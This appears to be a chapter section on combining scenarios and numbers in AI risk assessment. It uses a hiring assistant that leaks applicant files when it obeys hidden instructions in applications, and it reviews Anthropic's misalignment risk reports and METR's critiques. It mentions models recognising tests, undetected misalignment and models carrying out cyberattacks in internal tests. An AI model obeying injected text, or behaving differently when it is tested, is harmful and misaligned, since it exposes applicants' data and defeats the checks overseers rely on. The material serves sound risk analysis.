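By now the employer has an event-tree estimate, 300 simulated runs, notes from a staff exercise, an impact ratio and a set of reviewed cases. It can combine these numbers and descriptions in three main ways: by building scenarios and then quantifying them, by starting from a surprising number and reading the cases behind it, or by building two models separately and comparing the results.

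### Scenarios first, then numbers

Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as scenario building plus estimation, and argue that neither works alone. Analysts who estimate without scenarios tend to measure whatever is easiest to measure. If they only build scenarios, they can't weigh trade-offs, such as whether to spend $50,000 on a better filter or on training staff.

The employer's exercise shows how to combine numbers with qualitative judgment. The IT manager and the head of recruitment each left it to the other to switch off the assistant. The event tree has no branch for this delay because it stops when a file reaches the outsider. Suppose a successful attack sends ten files an hour until someone switches the assistant off. A one-hour delay then exposes ten applicants, and a six-hour delay exposes 60. The exercise revealed the missing branch, but it is a poor guide to how long the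 delay would last because the staff knew they were being watched. An unannounced drill would give a better estimate.

This approach counts only the scenarios somebody chose, so participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current estimates of AI risk are lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a risk limit but not that it stays within one, since the missing scenarios might push the total over.

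### Numbers first, then cases

An analyst can also start with records, find a figure that looks wrong, and read individual cases to find out why. Suppose the mix of jobs doesn't explain the employer's impact ratio of 0.75, so a reviewer reads 60 rejected applications from each group, with the names removed. The reviewer reads both groups' applications to see whether they differ. Many of group B's mention a career break, for which the assistant deducts ten points.

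People can find patterns in any set of files, so the employer goes back to the full records and counts the applicants who would have been selected without the deduction. There are 40 in group A and 30 in group B. Including them would raise group A's selection rate to 840/4,000 = 21% and group B's to 180/1,000 = 18%, which raises the ratio to 0.86. The deduction explains part of the gap, and the employer can look for other causes in another round of reading. Someone who knows the jobs also has to judge whether a career break is relevant to the work.

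Near misses should be treated the same way. Paté-Cornell recalls that several near misses preceded BP's 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew hoped that because the well had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not fail on their watch. If the number of leaks that reviewers stopped jumped from 50 a year to 300, the hiring assistant's supplier should read the new cases to find out whether attackers had a new trick or the filter had got worse.

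### Two models side by side

The workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several risk models, partly because different decisions need different models. An analyst deciding whether a system has crossed a limit needs a model that is clear near that limit, while one choosing between safeguards needs a model that accurately represents the causes of harm. Jackson and colleagues also argue that disagreement between models helps identify the assumptions that matter most.

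The employer already has two models of the leak, one in which the filter fails independently of the assistant and one in which it shares the assistant's weaknesses. Suppose three new safeguards cost about the same. Blocking attachments to unknown addresses would stop nine in ten of the remaining leaks, a second reviewer would stop half, and a filter from another supplier would miss 10% of leaks regardless of what had fooled the assistant.

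| Added safeguard | Leaks a year if the current filter fails independently | Leaks a year if it shares the assistant's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Block on attachments | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Second reviewer | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| Filter from another supplier | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two models' estimates of the current risk differ sixfold, but the block on attachments ranks first in both, so the employer can install it without knowing which model is right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. The second-ranked safeguard differs between the models because of a single assumption. Before buying either of the other safeguards, the employer should test the current filter on emails that the assistant was tricked into writing.

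Enforcing a limit takes more accuracy. Suppose the employer will accept at most one leak in ten years, or 0.1 a year. With no new safeguard, the assistant meets this limit in the first model, but in the second its leak rate is three times the limit. Jackson and colleagues argue that enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, whereas a rough estimate may be enough for setting priorities. The NRC made a similar distinction in 1979, when it let its staff use PRA to compare reactor designs but restricted their use of absolute probabilities. Blocking attachments would bring both estimates below 0.1, so the employer would no longer need to decide which model is right.

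Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging several models, as weather forecasters do, with more weight for those that predict better. Forecasters soon learn which model was right, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check models against, so the weights would be guesses. An equal average of the employer's two estimates is 0.175 leaks a year. That is a reasonable expectation for someone who finds both models equally plausible, but it is better to report both figures because the average hides the assumption the employer most needs to test.

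Agreement between models can also be misleading if they share inputs. Both columns of the table assume that the first reviewer misses half of the leaks. If the reviewer misses 90%, every figure in the table is too low by a factor of 1.8.

### The hiring assistant after testing

The first step of the event tree assumed that the assistant obeys 5% of hidden instructions. It obeyed none in 300 simulated runs, which gives an upper bound of about 1%. With the filter that shares its model, the estimate becomes

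20 × 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06 leaks a year

That is one leak every 17 years or so, compared with 0.3 a year before the tests.

The new figure is valid only if the 1% bound carries over to real use. For that, the tests must use varied, realistic texts and the same version and permissions as the deployed assistant, the assistant must not recognise the tests, and the judge must miss nothing. The employer must also assume that attackers will keep sending about 20 such applications a year and won't learn from their failures.

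The filter's miss rate of 0.6 may no longer apply either. It applied to the texts that fooled an assistant with a 5% failure rate. An assistant that obeys only one text in 100 is probably fooled by the most deceptive ones, which are also the most likely to fool a filter built on the same model. If the filter missed all of them, there would be 0.1 leaks a year, which is the employer's limit.

The figure of 0.06 also mixes an upper bound for the assistant with central guesses for everything else, so it is neither a best estimate nor a worst case. For a central estimate after zero failures, statisticians sometimes add one imaginary failure and one success, which gives 1/302, or about 0.3%. The chain then gives 0.02 leaks a year. For a pessimistic estimate, the employer could assume 40 attacks, a 1% failure rate for the assistant, and miss rates of 0.9 for the filter and 0.7 for the reviewer.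 That gives 0.25 leaks a year, close to the figure before the tests. The employer could then report a range of 0.02 to 0.25 leaks a year, depending mostly on how often the assistant obeys and how many attacks arrive.

This range covers only leaks caused by hidden instructions. The fault tree also included a stolen password, at about 0.02 leaks a year. That was minor compared with 0.3 from hidden instructions, but it is a quarter of the total when hidden instructions account for only 0.06, so the employer's next improvement might be a better login system.

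Combining the leak estimate with the impact ratio of 0.75 from the employer's bias audit in one safety score can hide a worse result for group B. Suppose the score is the average of the impact ratio and 1 minus the yearly number of leaks. Before the tests, it is (0.7 + 0.75)/2 = 0.725. If a new version of the assistant has 0.06 leaks a year but an impact ratio of 0.63, the score rises to (0.94 + 0.63)/2 = 0.785, even though group B gets 24 fewer interviews a year.

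In this score, preventing one leak every eight years offsets 24 lost interviews every year. Nobody chose that trade-off; it depends on the weights, and no measurement could show which weights are right. The two problems also need separate fixes, with a better filter to prevent theft and a fairer scoring rule to help group B.

The employer should still look at both results together, because fixing one problem can make the other worse. For example, it might try to stop hidden instructions by automatically rejecting every application that contains invisible text. If a CV template popular in group B inserts such text, that rule would improve the leak estimate but lower the impact ratio.

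### Which method should lead

How much weight the numbers deserve depends on what the employer knows about the problem:

| Situation | Example | What should lead | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent events with good records | Interview decisions | Numbers, with case review for anything odd | A rate or ratio with its margin of error |
| Rare events with a known structure | A leak through hidden instructions | Numbers in ranges, with a reason for each | The range and the assumptions it depends on most |
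| Events with an unknown structure | The assistant combines its tools in a way nobody foresaw | Scenarios and exercises | Possible paths, warning signs and gaps in the plan, without a headline probability |
| Disputed values | Whether a ratio of 0.75 is acceptable | Measurements plus the judgment of the people affected | The measurements, the options and people's objections to each |

One way to test whether the structure of a rare event is known is to have two teams draw the chain of events separately. If they draw much the same chain but choose different probabilities, ranges are appropriate. If the chains differ, a single probability would mostly reflect which team drew the chain. The loss-of-control preprint had this problem because its 12.8% estimate depended on one choice of six threats and their barriers.

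An assessment without a headline probability can still include measurements. The employer can measure how long its staff take to switch the assistant off, even though it can't say how likely the assistant is to combine its tools in some unforeseen way. A problem can also move up the table as incidents accumulate.

When people disagree about values, more data may narrow the dispute without ending it. A statistician can calculate the margin of error around 0.75, but has no special authority to decide whether the employer should count career breaks. The employer could show applicants how each option would affect both groups and ask which they consider fair. It shouldn't treat the majority view as final, because a small group could be outvoted every time.

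Some dangers call for a fixed rule instead of an estimate. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risks. They recommend the same for AI, but acknowledge that today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees about their behaviour. Guarantees about the system around a model are easier to give. If the hiring assistant has no access to payroll records, the employer doesn't need to estimate how often it would leak them.

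### Preferences in words and false precision in numbers

Paté-Cornell warns that a verbal rating can mix facts with preferences. The head of recruitment may call a leak "unlikely" because the department could lose its assistant if the rating were higher. With an event tree, the same person would have to say which of the four factors is too high. Paté-Cornell wants analysts to estimate the risk before they bring in the decision-maker's attitude to it.

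Verbal ratings also make it hard to assess combined risks. Paté-Cornell gives the example of three storms that converged off the coast of Maine and did much more damage than they would have done one after another. No one could have foreseen that from three separate ratings of "moderate".

Numbers can make people seem to know more than they do, and they can hide preferences. If the head of recruitment argued each of the four factors down by 30%, no single change would look dishonest, but the estimate would fall from 0.3 leaks a year to 0.07, below the employer's limit. The $200,000 cost of a leak also depends on a choice about whether to count only the employer's expenses or the applicants' distress too.

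Paté-Cornell's objection is therefore convincing when a rating is given without reasons, but a number given that way has much the same fault. The employer can reduce both problems by having people write down a range and a reason for each factor before they see the total, and by setting its limit before seeing the result. Paté-Cornell also advises using experts only for the parts they know from experience. The IT manager might estimate how often the filter fails, and the recruiters might estimate how often a busy colleague approves an email without reading it.

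A verbal judgment is more honest than a number when nobody has a basis for estimating a range. A manager learns more from "We found no way to estimate this" than from a figure of 10% that someone entered just to fill in a box on a form.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to model how a large-scale risk could lead to harm and to estimate that risk. This is the scenarios-first design. But the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what they are. The code also leaves the form of the estimate open, so two developers could follow it and still publish results that nobody can compare.

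California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is more specific about severity. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers of the most advanced models must define thresholds for such risks, assess their models against those thresholds, and publish the assessments and their safety measures.

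The definition has a number for the harm but not for its probability. One model might have a one in ten chance each year of contributing to 60 deaths, and another a one in ten million chance. Whether both count depends on what "plausibly" means. The 1986 American safety goals for nuclear reactors went further by specifying how small the risk to people living nearby should be.

Federal law could still change what California requires. A draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Congress had not passed any such law by early December 2026.

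Companies also state their own thresholds mostly in words. Jackson and colleagues cite the phrase "meaningful uplift", which refers to help with making a biological weapon. The phrase describes the right concern, but two evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results showed meaningful uplift. A threshold defined by risk would specify how much additional harm is too much, and with what probability.

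### Anthropic's rating and METR's reviews

Anthropic rates the risk that its models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was still "very low" in February 2026 but rose to "low" in August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Three models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The new label shows that the assessed risk rose, but without a numerical range for each label, nobody can tell whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

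Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* builds its rating from a series of claims, much like an event tree in words. It rates as "very unlikely" the possibility that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. If they do, it is "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. One reader might read these phrases as a 1% chance of misalignment and a 30% chance that the safeguards fail, for a combined probability of 0.3%. Another might read them as 10% and 45%, which gives 4.5%, or 15 times as much.

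The "very unlikely" judgment rests on four weaker claims. Each calls such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on different evidence, such as experience with earlier models or the latest alignment tests. Separate pieces of moderate evidence can together justify a strong conclusion. But if models behave well because they recognise tests, the evidence from earlier models and the latest results could both be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

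In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. In October they tentatively agreed that the risk had been low in July. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

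These conclusions are compatible, because an estimate can be right even if the evidence for it is weak. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk were low, but also 70% of the time if it were high. By Bayes' rule, the rating reduces the reader's suspicion only slightly:

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 7.6%

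If the methods missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same rating would reduce the estimated probability of a high risk to about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show why a risk rating should come with a judgment of how likely the methods were to detect a problem.

METR's reasons for agreeing matter as much as the agreement, because a rating of "low" doesn't show what keeps the risk low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought it was mainly the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If they are right, the rating could become out of date with the next, more capable model, whereas a rating based mainly on safeguards might last longer.

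The review was also fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and they say they didn't change their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their work. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

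METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about a different risk, that AI could speed up AI research dangerously. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached its threshold of doubling the pace of progress from before AI began to help, but it was less confident of this than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

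Jackson and colleagues describe this difficulty with enforcing limits. Two assessors can agree that a risk is low while disagreeing about whether progress is 1.8 or 2.2 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If an estimate of the speed-up could be wrong by 30% in either direction, a true doubling could be measured as only a 1.4-fold speed-up. A company that takes its threshold seriously should therefore act before its central estimate reaches that threshold.

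A threshold also has little force unless crossing it has consequences. In a dispute Mowshowitz reports, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the latest version of the company's safety policy abandons its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when a threshold turns out to be badly chosen, but it also lets a company reconsider the limit when it is most tempted to.

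Outsiders have little opportunity to check METR's judgment about AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Much of the most informative evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

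The workshop participants suggested that a company publish the general structure of its risk model and show sensitive figures only to trusted reviewers. Anthropic already publishes its chain of claims. It could add a numerical range to each claim that it has some basis for estimating. It could also let reviewers state publicly which ranges they would change and by how much, even if the evidence behind the ranges stays secret.
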